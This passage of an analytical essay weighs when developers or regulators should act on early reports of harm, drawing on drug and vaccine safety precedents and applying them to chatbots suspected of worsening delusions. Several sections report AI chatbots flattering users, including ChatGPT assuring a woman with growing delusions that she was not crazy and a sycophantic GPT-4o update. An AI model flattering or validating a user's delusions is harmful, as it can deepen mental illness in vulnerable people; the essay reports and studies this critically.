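Grünenthal did have early reports of a different harm. In October 1959 a neurologist asked the company about three patients with nerve damage. It replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although it had been receiving complaints of cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases of nerve damage, and the company took steps to make the drug available only on prescription.

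Those reports mattered for the birth defects too. One of the fathers Lenz met suspected Contergan because he had read that it damaged nerves. The reports also helped make Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the FDA, doubt that it was safe. Her delay kept it off the American market, although the company seeking approval had already sent pills to doctors for trials. A product that has one unexpected effect may well have others, which is a good reason to take a first severe report seriously even if the harm itself is treatable.

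Conclusive evidence against thalidomide came only after its withdrawal. A Scottish doctor, Speirs, asked ten mothers of malformed babies what they had taken and got vague or negative answers. Time's *Medicine* reported in 1962 that he then had the prescription records searched and found that at least eight of them had taken Distaval, a brand of thalidomide. As late as April 1962, Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, doubted that the drug was responsible. He later wrote that "the real proof came" when the epidemic disappeared after the withdrawal, so nobody could have had that proof while thalidomide was still on sale.

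The case for early action was also unusually strong for thalidomide because the defect was so rare. A Munich gynaecologist who saw an affected child in 1959 could find no similar case in the German literature, or in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. The James Lind Library attributes the discovery to how visually striking and almost unheard of the abnormality was. Three such babies in five weeks were very unlikely to be a coincidence, but three psychotic episodes among several hundred million chatbot users could easily be one.

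### The argument applied to chatbots

Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist who led the search of hospital records, has made a similar argument about AI. His 2023 warning about chatbots and delusions was "merely based on speculation", according to *Chatbots and delusions*. By 2025 he had cases to point to, and he subtitled his editorial that year, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases".

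He had also proposed a mechanism. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he explains that developers optimise chatbots using feedback from users, which has made the chatbots tend to confirm and praise whatever a user tells them. Someone who is becoming deluded needs to be guided back to reality instead. This fits with Sharma and colleagues' finding at Anthropic that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs.

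Østergaard does not claim to have proved that chatbots cause psychosis. The announcement of the Danish study says that it "does not document a direct causal relationship", and he has called for research to replace gut feelings and anecdotes. But he thinks the evidence is good enough to conclude that people with a severe mental illness should be cautious about using chatbots, and that governments should stop letting companies decide whether their own products are safe enough. He told Aarhus University that leaving this decision to companies is "simply too risky". He says countries took about 20 years to start regulating social media, and he sees the same thing happening again.

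The advice to patients seems right on this evidence, because they lose little by following it and can ignore it if their own experience has been good. The case for regulation needs more evidence, because 38 patients whose illness may have worsened do not show that companies are bad judges of their own products. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is better evidence of that, since the company tested the model, released it and then learned from its users what was wrong.

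Lenz wanted thalidomide off the market until someone had shown that it was safe, an approach sometimes called precautionary. His demand was reasonable because he already had strong evidence against that drug, but applying it to every product would rule out nearly all of them. No trial, however large, can exclude every rate of harm above zero, so no developer could show in advance that a chatbot never harms anyone. Østergaard asks for an intermediate level of proof for chatbots used as therapists. He wants controlled trials as rigorous as those for any other treatment, which a company could carry out.

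*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes independent monitoring of AI systems, in which severity would determine which findings go to the developer, to regulators and to national cybersecurity bodies. A single grave incident would be enough to escalate, while a large number of minor ones might not be. Severity would depend partly on who the user is. The paper's example is a user who poorly understands what the AI system is but has the power to make serious decisions, which might describe an elderly person with failing judgement who still controls the family's savings.

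Williams and Scurrell do not explain how to weigh such factors, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated them. This could matter in the most worrying cases. Their table for teenagers emphasises weak self-control and the risk that AI will replace human company, but not the power to make serious decisions. A monitor who followed their example too literally might rank a suicidal 14-year-old below a pensioner who was given bad investment advice. They surely do not intend this, since a 14-year-old's suicide is among the first incidents they mention, but a rule that depends on severity needs a definition of it. They are not proposing to replace counting altogether, since they also want regulators to add up minor incidents to catch harms that build slowly.

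### Tragedies among the users of any large product

One objection to acting on the first reports is that some users of any popular product will die or fall ill soon after using it. If every such case required action, a company with hundreds of millions of users would be acting constantly.

The hospital rules limit the problem by excluding most tragedies, including harm that comes mainly from the natural course of an illness. From January 2027, an event must also be serious, clearly tied to a patient's care and "largely preventable" to count, according to the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Transition Webinar Series* (2026). For an AI system, people who favour early action would also require a plausible way for the product to have contributed to the harm, such as the one Østergaard describes.

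The first breakdown of the woman whose chat logs Pierre and colleagues studied would meet these conditions. As her delusion grew, the chatbot told her that she was not crazy, when it clearly could have replied differently, and she ended up in hospital. Her second breakdown meets them less clearly, because ChatGPT did little to encourage it. A breakdown would not meet them if the person had only asked a chatbot for a recipe the night before.

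These conditions would rule out many coincidences, but not all. People who are becoming psychotic often talk about their new beliefs, and some of them will talk to a chatbot that agrees. Someone who would have been hospitalized anyway may leave a transcript that looks exactly like a case where the chatbot caused the harm. Harm also looks preventable in hindsight, since anyone who knows how a conversation ended can find a reply that should have been better.

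This uncertainty may not matter much when the response is an investigation or a repair to the model. The Joint Commission's new list includes nine events that count "regardless of the outcome". One is bringing an unapproved device into the restricted area around an MRI scanner, which a hospital should investigate even if nobody was hurt. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a user he is a prophet, its developer should correct the mistake whether or not the user would have become ill anyway. Withdrawing the chatbot or restricting what it will discuss would require better evidence that it is doing harm.

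## The case for waiting until rates are known

People who would wait for rates think that a restriction needs better evidence than a handful of transcripts, and that getting it requires counting how often harm occurs. They need not believe that chatbots are harmless. They point out that even a harmless chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would be the subject of many alarming reports, so a company that reads only the reports cannot tell whether its product caused any of the harm.

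The Human Line Project collected 102 accounts of delusions through its form in about six months. If ChatGPT's weekly users developed psychosis at the rate seen before its release, they would have that many new cases in about four hours, even if ChatGPT caused none of them.

### A billion users

Andy Masley, a blogger who calls himself a critic of AI, made an early version of this argument in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (June 2025). He was responding to articles about people who had come to believe that ChatGPT was God.

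Masley starts with about a billion weekly chatbot users, or one person in eight. Worldwide, about 24 million people have schizophrenia and 40 million have bipolar disorder. He cites a study that found religious delusions in 25–39% of patients with schizophrenia and 15–22% of those with mania or bipolar disorder, which gives 12 to 18 million people prone to such delusions. He takes the higher figure, about 1 person in 444. If these people use chatbots as much as everyone else does, about 2.25 million of them are weekly users. He then assumes, from the press coverage, that 10,000 people believe a chatbot is God, or 1 user in 100,000. He does not find this surprising, given that over two million users are already prone to religious delusions.

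He would expect the same of any product this popular. Thousands of YouTube viewers could believe that God speaks to them through recommended videos, and nobody would ask what YouTube was doing to prevent this. He thinks that without ChatGPT, many of the people in these stories would have found similar material through Google.

Masley calls his estimate very rough, and some of the inputs are easy to fault. The headline behind his 10,000 said "tens of thousands", and people who are unwell may use chatbots more than others do. The bigger problem is that he compares 2.25 million people who *could* develop a religious delusion with 10,000 who have one. If chatbots caused a delusion in 1 of every 225 of those vulnerable users, the result would be 10,000 cases, the number he finds unsurprising. His figures are therefore as compatible with a harmful product as with a harmless one.

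OpenAI's later estimate that some 600,000 weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania has the same ambiguity. It would support Masley's point that a great many people in this state use ChatGPT, but it does not establish what caused that state.

Masley also gives little weight to when the cases occurred. One of the articles reported that the number of believers rose sharply in April and May 2025. He suggests that this only reflected growth in use, because ChatGPT's weekly users doubled around then. But OpenAI also released its sycophantic GPT-4o update that April, so the timing fits either explanation. Telling them apart would require checking whether cases grew faster than use, and no such comparison has appeared.

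What the chatbots wrote is harder to explain by the number of users alone. In the logs that Pierre and colleagues read, ChatGPT answered a woman's questions about her dead brother and then assured her that she wasn't crazy. A YouTube video cannot respond to a viewer in this way. Masley replies that ChatGPT says such things only to users who push it to, and that anyone who does this and then believes the result has already lost touch with reality. He is partly right, since the same woman later found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate". But with the April update, ChatGPT praised nearly everyone, whether or not they had pushed it to.

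Masley also objects to the remedy. He wants companies to treat him like an adult, which includes letting him have ChatGPT play God if that amuses him. He thinks a company could protect every vulnerable user only by making its chatbot too restrictive for people like him to enjoy. In his view, deluded people need therapy, medication and help staying away from products that might harm them. This is a good argument against banning role-play that a user has asked for, but a much weaker one against correcting a model that flatters people unprompted.

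Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, shares Masley's premise but reaches a different conclusion. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, he describes 12 patients admitted to hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after obsessive chatbot use. Many had other risk factors, such as a mental illness, drug use or an infection. "A.I. isn't causing psychosis," he said, but he thinks it makes episodes come on faster and more severely. On this view, millions of vulnerable users are a reason for more concern, because they are the people a flattering chatbot can hurt. He compares chatbots to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without causing it in every smoker. That comparison also supports waiting for rates, because researchers established the danger of smoking by comparing rates in smokers and non-smokers. Sakata's 12 cases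 have no comparison group, so they cannot show that the episodes would have been milder without a chatbot.

### A survey of friends and relatives

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to estimate the rate directly. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked his readers in 2025 to take a survey without telling them what it was about, and 4,156 did. The main question was whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases.

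To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends. That makes 623,400 people, so 77 is about 1 in 8,000. Because he reckoned that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly figure and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

He also asked for descriptions, and 66 were clear enough to classify. Six did not sound psychotic. The other 60 included 19 people who already had a psychotic illness, 19 who had some other major risk factor, and 16 who had picked up odd ideas but remained mostly normal. Only six had become fully psychotic with no known history or risk factor. If "AI psychosis" means only cases like those six, it is about a tenth as common, or 1 in 100,000 people a year.

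Few people could list their 100 closest friends, so Alexander tested the method by also asking respondents how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. The answers implied 0.3% for twins, against a true figure of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3%. This suggests that 150 is about the right number of contacts. But people who know a friend's name may not know that he spent a week in a psychiatric ward or, if they do, that he had been talking to a chatbot.

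The estimate could also be too low or too high for other reasons. The 623,400 includes people who have never used a chatbot (one Astral Codex Ten reader commented that none of his friends used one), so the rate among users must be higher. But ChatGPT had been available for nearly three years by then, and if the cases were spread over that whole time, the yearly rate would be lower. Alexander's readers are also richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people, and he cannot tell which way that would bias the result. The strict estimate depends on only six people, so chance could easily have halved or doubled it.

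He offers the figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates. They also do not show causation, because they include friends who became psychotic while using a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot contributed.

Alexander nevertheless treats AI psychosis as real but rare. He thinks chatbots help some people who are already psychotic elaborate their delusions, and bring out odd beliefs that others would have kept to themselves. He suggests that in a few people, a new belief causes excitement and lost sleep, which worsen the delusions until a full psychotic episode follows. He compares this to *folie à deux*, in which an isolated person comes to share the delusions of someone they live with.

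A low rate can still mean many cases when a product has many users. If his rates held for ChatGPT's 850 million weekly users, which is a big assumption, there would be about 85,000 cases a year by the loose definition and 8,500 by the strict one. The strict definition leaves out most of the people clinicians worry about. If a drug triggered seizures only in people with epilepsy, doctors would still say it caused seizures.

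### How publicity produces reports

News coverage can also increase the number of reports. In 2017, New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a generic version of venlafaxine, an antidepressant, which the authorities described as pharmaceutically identical to the earlier brand. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of side effects that followed. The monthly average rose from about 6 before any coverage to 79 during four months in 2018 when television news carried patients' stories. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories had mentioned, rose from fewer than one a month to 24.

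The thirteenfold rise in reports is not evidence that harm rose thirteenfold. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. Some patients may instead have noticed symptoms they already had, or blamed the new pills for a depression that was returning anyway. The coverage may also have led people to report genuine reactions that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, since by earlier estimates fewer than 10% of drug reactions reach a national database.

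The same could happen with chatbots. In *AI Psychosis?*, Halassa suggests that alarming coverage affects how people experience a chatbot and how they later explain their distress. A man whose marriage ended during a manic episode may read an article about AI psychosis and conclude that his chatbot was to blame. He may be right, but he probably would not have filed a report if he hadn't read the article.

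Lawsuits have a similar effect. Lawyers look for clients who used the product, and the doctor, the family and the law firm can each report the same injury. *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments* (Moore, Furberg and colleagues, 2011) excluded reports to the FDA that were tied to legal claims because they were likely to be duplicates.

Publicity also affects the people who read the reports. Psychologists use the term *availability* for the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A dead teenager with a name, a photograph and a chat log comes to mind more easily than the millions of users who came to no harm. In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how this habit can feed on itself, a process they called an availability cascade. A striking case makes a danger seem more likely, so more people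 talk about it, which makes it seem more likely still. Eventually doubters keep quiet for fear of seeming callous, and officials feel they must act. Everyone involved can be sincere and the danger can be real, but people can no longer judge the amount of harm by the amount of alarm.

### Varenicline

The best precedent for waiting is varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking and is sold in the United States as Chantix. Nearly 4,000 people had taken it in trials, with no sign of suicidal behaviour, and the FDA approved it in May 2006. By November 2007 the agency was reviewing reports of suicidal thoughts, some from the manufacturer, Pfizer, and others from newspapers and the internet. According to the FDA's *Early Communication About an Ongoing Safety Review*, a "highly-publicized case" of erratic behaviour that ended in a patient's death led the agency to ask Pfizer for similar cases.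 The notice said that varenicline's role was unclear, because giving up smoking can itself cause low mood and worsen mental illness.

By February 2008 the database held 491 reports of suicidal thinking or behaviour, including 39 suicides. On a press call, FDA officials described a number of "compelling cases" that truly looked like the result of the drug (FDA, 2008). They had good reasons to think so, because some patients had no psychiatric history, and some had changed while they were still smoking, so nicotine withdrawal could not explain the change.

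A reporter asked how many people had taken the drug, and an official gave Pfizer's estimate of about 5 million. Nobody calculated, as Masley would have, how many suicides to expect among that many people without the drug. The American suicide rate was then about 11 per 100,000 people a year, so among 5 million people taking a 12-week course, around 130 would have died by suicide even if the drug had no effect. The 39 reported suicides were fewer than that. This doesn't show that the drug was safe, since most suicides among its users were probably never reported to the FDA, but it does show that little could be concluded from the total.

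In July 2009, the FDA added a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and required the manufacturers of varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug, to run a large trial. The reports received by September 2010, before the trial began, seemed to be strong evidence against varenicline. Moore and colleagues found that 31% of the serious reports about varenicline involved depression or suicidal behaviour, compared with 5% for nicotine patches, gum and similar products, an odds ratio of 8.4. They concluded that varenicline was unsuitable as a first choice for people trying to quit.

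They had compared shares of reports because the total number depends on how many people take a drug. As a check, they looked at reports of headaches and pain, and found no significant difference between the products. But the news stories and official warnings about Chantix had been about suicide, so the check could not detect publicity that affected only that kind of report.

The EAGLES trial ran from 2011 to 2015. Researchers in 16 countries randomly assigned about 8,000 smokers, half of them with a psychiatric disorder, to varenicline, bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo. Neither the patients nor the staff knew which treatment each patient was taking. The staff asked directly about psychiatric symptoms at each visit, so the count did not depend on who had seen news coverage.

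Among smokers with no psychiatric disorder, 3.1% of those on varenicline had a significant psychiatric reaction, compared with 4.1% on placebo. An eightfold increase would have been obvious. The agency removed the boxed warning in December 2016, ten years after approving the drug and more than seven after imposing the warning.

People who favour waiting can argue that even a warning that left the drug on sale did harm. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use*, found that the number of American veterans taking varenicline fell by 69% in the year after the February 2008 advisory. They estimated that this may have led to 454 deaths from continued smoking, though they admit that the number is speculative. Davies and Thomas (2016), in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*, argued that patients and doctors would take the boxed warning to mean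 that the drug caused the harm, which the evidence did not support.

But EAGLES left doubt about varenicline's safety for smokers with a psychiatric disorder. In that group, 12.2% of those on varenicline had a significant reaction, against 9.5% of those on placebo. When it removed the boxed warning, the FDA (2016) wrote that the risk was "lower than previously suspected" but still present, especially in people with a past or current mental illness. *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events from varenicline* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the trial to test whether it had shown that the drug was safe or had only failed to show that it was dangerous. For smokers without a psychiatric disorder, the results were about twelve times as likely if varenicline added no risk as if it added the risk the trial was designed to detect. For those with one, they were only about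 twice as likely, which Beard and colleagues count as inconclusive.

The trial also excluded anyone the investigators considered at high risk of self-harm, and it was far too small to measure suicide itself. So after a decade and 8,000 volunteers, researchers could reassure most smokers but were less sure about the people whose cases had looked most worrying. The equivalent group for chatbots would be people with a history of psychosis or mania.

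### Weight-loss drugs

The more recent alarm, over GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy and Zepbound, ended more clearly. These drugs imitate a gut hormone that reduces appetite. The FDA began investigating them in July 2023 after reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in patients. In January 2024 it said it had found no link but could not rule out that "a small risk may exist", according to WTOP's *Popular weight-loss drugs shouldn’t carry suicide warnings, FDA says* (2026).

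No single trial had enough cases to support a firmer conclusion, so the agency pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with nearly 108,000 patients. It also used insurance records to compare 1.2 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.1 million who had started another kind of diabetes drug. Neither analysis found an increased risk. In January 2026 the FDA asked the manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the three weight-loss products that carried it (FDA, 2026).

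The FDA had put that warning on the labels when it approved the drugs, before the new reports came in, because patients taking other, older weight-loss medicines had reported suicidal thoughts. The agency responded to the new reports by investigating, and patients could keep taking the drugs in the meantime. People who favour waiting would consider this response close to ideal.

Australia's regulator, the TGA, made the opposite choice. On 1 December 2025, six weeks before the American decision, it extended its warning about suicidal thoughts to every GLP-1 drug on the market. The agency's database contained 72 reports of suicidal ideation that September (Australian Pharmacist, 2025), and its expert committee had found "insufficient evidence for causality" (Koehn, 2025, *TGA issues new safety alerts for GLP-1RA class*). A warning of "potential risk" is defensible on that evidence, but it may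 still do harm, given how veterans and their doctors reacted to the varenicline warning.

### What the wait would be for

In both precedents, there were ways to find out the answer. Researchers could give half the patients a placebo, and the FDA could order manufacturers to pay for a trial or could check insurance records to see who had taken which drug. So anyone who asked patients to wait for the results of EAGLES could tell them that results were coming.

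No comparable trial of a general-purpose chatbot seems to exist. Researchers at Dartmouth have tested a therapy chatbot, with promising results, but those results are weak evidence about a product that people use unsupervised for hours at night. A trial like EAGLES would be hard to run because users know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and many potential controls already use one. At Alexander's rate, the strict form of AI psychosis would also be far too rare for a trial of 8,000 people. If results came seven years after the first warning, the model that prompted it would have been retired long before.

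The insurance-record method faces a different obstacle because only the developers know who uses their chatbots and how much. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who used to lead safety work at OpenAI, warning that AI companies will be more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. A developer that keeps the data needed to calculate the rates to itself has a much weaker case for waiting than Pfizer had while EAGLES was running.

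A developer could still run a smaller experiment, randomly giving some users a version of the model trained to push back on delusional beliefs and others the current version, then comparing how often each group's conversations become delusional. This would test whether the flattery makes delusions worse, as Østergaard and Sakata suspect, and with hundreds of millions of users it might take weeks instead of years. It would not measure psychosis or show whether using a chatbot is worse than not using one.

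## The case for matching the response to the strength of the evidence

Supporters of matching the response to the evidence doubt that any single standard of proof can determine when to act, because a developer's possible responses differ greatly in how much they burden users and how easily the developer can undo them. One report might justify saving a conversation log, but a hundred might not justify shutting down a service that hundreds of millions of people use.

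### Hill on when to act

This view goes back at least to *The Environment and Disease*, a 1965 address by the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill to doctors who studied illness caused by work. Epidemiologists know the address for its list of nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. It ends with a shorter, less famous passage about what to do next.

Hill thought scientists should judge evidence on its merits, whatever the consequences of their conclusions, but he expected them to apply "differential standards" when recommending action. Relatively slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence might be enough to replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace with a safer one. They would need very strong evidence before making people burn at home a fuel they disliked, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar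 they enjoyed.

He was asking for very strong evidence, not certainty, and researchers knew how to get it. Studies had already found that smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. He also warned that the incompleteness of science gives nobody the freedom to postpone the action that existing knowledge "appears to demand at a given time".

Hill chose the morning-sickness drug as an example because he thought a mistake would do no great harm. "The good lady and the pharmaceutical industry will doubtless survive," he said, little more than three years after the withdrawal of thalidomide. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, object that he had no support for this and that he dismissed what the women wanted. They note the irony that Bendectin, a popular morning-sickness drug, later left the market and was eventually rehabilitated.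 But they think the principle behind the example may be his most important lesson: a step that does more good than harm on average is worth taking without statistical proof, while a very burdensome step requires enough certainty of a substantial benefit.

Phillips and Goodman acknowledge that this makes Hill sound more like a modern decision theorist than he was. He gave no method for working out how much evidence each step needs.

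### Calculating the threshold

Doctors have a similar problem when deciding whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, showed how to calculate the probability of disease at which treatment becomes worthwhile. The simplest version of their calculation, which leaves out further tests, also gives the action threshold for a product.

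Let p be the probability that the product really causes the suspected harm. If it does, taking a certain step leaves people better off by an amount B than doing nothing would. If it does not, the same step leaves them worse off by an amount C. The average gain from taking the step is therefore

pB − (1 − p)C.

This is above zero when p(B + C) is greater than C, so the step is worth taking when

p > C / (B + C).

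B and C must be in the same units, and B is the benefit left after subtracting the step's own downsides. Only the ratio of B to C affects the threshold. Someone who would accept up to 20 equally bad false alarms to catch one real harm has in effect set B at 20 times C.

In an invented example, a developer has reports that its chatbot encourages delusions. It could change the default so that the model questions such beliefs more often. This change is easy to reverse and would mildly annoy some users, so C is 1. If the harm is real, the change would prevent a good part of it, so B is 20. The threshold is therefore 1/21, or about 5%. Withdrawing the chatbot instead would prevent more harm (B = 50) but deprive everyone of a useful product (C = 30), so the threshold would be 30/80, or 37.5%.

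If the developer thinks there is a 15% chance that the harm is real, it should change the default and leave the chatbot on sale. Changing the default has an average gain of about 2, while withdrawing the chatbot has an average loss of 18. The formula does not cover the harder problem of estimating that probability from a handful of cases.

The two thresholds can lead the developer to withdraw the chatbot too soon if it compares each step only with doing nothing. If the probability that the harm is real rises to 40%, withdrawal is better than doing nothing, but the developer has already changed the default, which gains 20 if the harm is real. Withdrawal would add only 30 to that gain, and would lose an extra 29 if the harm is not real. The threshold for withdrawal after the default change is therefore 29/59, or about 49%, so at 40% the developer should still leave the chatbot on sale.

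It could also make the opposite mistake of assuming that the repair worked. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2018) extended Pauker and Kassirer's method to treatments that sometimes fail. If the change of default had only an even chance of working, its threshold would roughly double to just under 10%, and a 15% probability would still justify it. But if the change then failed, withdrawal would still offer its full gain of 50, and the threshold for withdrawal would drop back to around 37%.

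### When waiting is worth more than acting

So far the developer has had to decide at once, without learning more. A doctor can often order a test first, and Pauker and Kassirer's full method includes this option. The method sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result. The size of this middle range depends on how reliable and how risky the test is.

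Waiting to learn more can be right even when the probability that the harm is real is above C/(B + C). In the invented chatbot example, that probability is 40%. If the default can't be changed, withdrawing the chatbot at once has an average gain of 2. Suppose, though, that a month's investigation would settle the question, and that the benefit of withdrawal builds up evenly over a year. Waiting a month would lose about 4 of the 50 points if the harm is real, but would avoid the entire loss of 30 if it is not. The average gain from waiting is about 18.

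That comparison assumes that withdrawal is permanent, perhaps because users would move to other products and not return. If the developer could take the chatbot down for a month and bring it back without lasting damage, a false alarm would mean losing only a month of service, and pausing would do slightly better than waiting. The developer can make an easily reversed change, such as the new default, while it investigates.

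Waiting for more evidence is also pointless if that evidence could not change the decision. In an example from the National Academies, a patient's probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. A doctor who would treat the patient at either probability has no reason to order the test first. Similarly, if a study could move the developer's 15% only to 8% or 30%, the new default would be justified and withdrawal unjustified either way. The study might still be worth doing, but the developer should not wait for it before changing the default.

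Waiting has no value if nobody is running the study, which is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for population rates on chatbots and psychosis.

### The steps open to an AI developer

An AI developer has more options than keeping or withdrawing a product. From roughly the least to the most burdensome, they are:

| Step | What a false alarm costs | How easily the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|
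| Preserve the conversation logs | Some privacy | Easily, by deleting them later |
| Investigate the cases | Staff time, and distress for families who must answer questions | Nothing to undo |
| Warn users or doctors | Needless worry, and some people give up a useful product | With difficulty, because people remember warnings |
| Change a default | Slightly worse or more annoying replies for many users | Within days |
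| Restrict a group or a feature | Something that those users value | Fairly easily, though some will have left |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Whatever the new version did better | Within days, if both versions still exist |
| Withdraw the product | The whole product, for everyone | With difficulty, once users have moved elsewhere |

Preserving the logs requires the least evidence, and it is also the most urgent step because a developer cannot recover deleted conversations. The developer can still warn users next month if it decides not to today.

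The order of the other steps depends on the case. A warning is easy to issue but may harm the people who read it, as the 69% fall in varenicline use among American veterans suggests. A rollback can be one of the mildest options when the trouble began with an update. Users lost little when OpenAI reversed its sycophantic GPT-4o update, because they had been content with the previous version only days earlier. However, a rollback doesn't help if the older version has the same fault.

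Withdrawal may also prevent less harm than its supporters expect. Someone who spends every night telling a chatbot about a conspiracy may switch to another chatbot. Withdrawal achieves little if the replacement is equally flattering, but the case for it is much stronger if the replacement is safer and just as useful, since users then lose little.

### The Janssen vaccine

American regulators had to choose among steps like these in April 2021, after reports of rare blood clots in people who had received Johnson & Johnson's Janssen COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA had authorised the vaccine for emergency use that February.

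The FDA made its decisions together with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. On 13 April, CDC and FDA (2021) described six women aged 18 to 48 who had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low counts of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. Their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, so the reported rate was below one in a million. The agencies recommended pausing use of the vaccine while they reviewed the cases.

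The agencies had several reasons to take six cases seriously. Clots and low platelets are an unusual combination, and doctors in Europe had recently reported similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way. The agencies also wanted to alert doctors before more patients arrived, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

A pause also meant little disruption to vaccination in the United States, where the vaccine made up less than 5% of the shots recorded by then, according to the White House's COVID-19 coordinator (quoted in Advisory Board, 2021). The FDA's acting head expected the pause to last "a matter of days".

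The pause in vaccinations lasted ten days. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes what the agencies and the CDC's vaccine advisers learned in that time. There were now 15 confirmed cases of clotting among about 8 million doses. All 15 patients had gone to hospital, and three had died. Thirteen were women under 50, for whom the reported rate was 7 per million doses, compared with 0.9 per million for older women. Publicity probably brought some of the new cases to light, but this was less of a problem than for venlafaxine, the antidepressant in New Zealand, because publicity can't cause clots and doctors at the two agencies had confirmed each case.

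The advisers then compared these risks with the deaths that the vaccine could prevent. Resuming its use at half the earlier pace for six months would prevent an estimated 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19 and cause about 26 cases of the clotting disorder. The balance was much closer for women under 50, among whom a million doses would prevent six deaths and 297 hospital admissions and cause seven cases of the disorder. But this comparison was with no vaccination, and a young woman who could easily get one of the other vaccines had little reason to accept even a small risk of clots.

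On 23 April the advisers voted 10 to 4 to recommend the vaccine again for all adults, and the FDA added a warning about the clots. The four opponents wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women. The advisers had also considered limiting the vaccine to people over 50, which would have avoided nearly all the expected clotting cases but lost most of the benefit. It would also have caused trouble for local programmes that relied on a single-dose vaccine to reach homeless or housebound people.

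Later figures showed that the review had underestimated the risk. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports 54 cases and eight deaths among 14.1 million doses by the end of August. Thirty-nine of those patients had received the vaccine before the pause, but the agencies knew of only 15 cases when they ended it. Women under 50 made up about half of the 54 cases, compared with 13 of the first 15. An AI developer that restricts a feature only for the group seen in the first few reports could likewise miss many of the people the feature harms.

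The regulators took further steps as they learned more. In December 2021, after the FDA had concluded that the evidence supported a causal link, the advisers voted 15 to 0 to recommend other vaccines over Janssen's. In May 2022 the FDA limited Janssen's vaccine to adults who could not get another vaccine or would otherwise refuse vaccination. Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022), in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*, put the rate of the disorder at 3.23 cases per million doses by then, slightly below the 3.83 in the December analysis. But a restriction now did much less harm, because other vaccines, scarce in April 2021, had become plentiful.

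Farizo and colleagues also report that the original trial included one case of the disorder among nearly 22,000 vaccinated people. Researchers could not tell whether the vaccine had caused it. At the rate found later, a trial of that size had about a 1 in 12 chance of including any cases.

The regulators began with one of the most drastic steps, a complete halt, when their evidence was weakest. This still fits the threshold argument, because the halt was short and most Americans could get a different vaccine. South Africa also paused, but there the step had more serious drawbacks. According to Absolutely Maybe's *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, the country had no other vaccine to fall back on and lost two weeks just as a new wave of infections was starting.

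### Whether the pause was worth it

The pause itself probably prevented very few clots. Americans had been receiving a little over a million doses of the vaccine a week, so ten more days at that pace would have caused about six cases and perhaps one death. Most of the possible benefit came from what the agencies learned and told people. They could have investigated and alerted doctors without stopping vaccination, as the FDA later did with weight-loss drugs, so the benefit of the pause was only what it added to those steps.

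Even the alert to doctors had no visible effect on survival. Five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated after it. None of those who died had received intravenous heparin, and they typically died a day after reaching hospital. The warning may have done more to prevent cases, because the number of cases per dose fell by about half after the pause. Perhaps more young women were choosing other vaccines, but there were too few cases to be sure.

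Critics feared that the pause would make people distrust all the COVID-19 vaccines. It clearly damaged trust in Janssen's vaccine. The share of Americans willing to take it fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April, according to MacNeil and colleagues.

The evidence on the other vaccines is more reassuring. *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J and J vaccine pause* (Northwestern University, 2021) reports that researchers went back to 1,143 unvaccinated people a few days after the announcement and found their intentions stable, with a modest shift in favour of vaccination. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) reports no significant change in the trend of hesitancy in a large government survey, though people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety.

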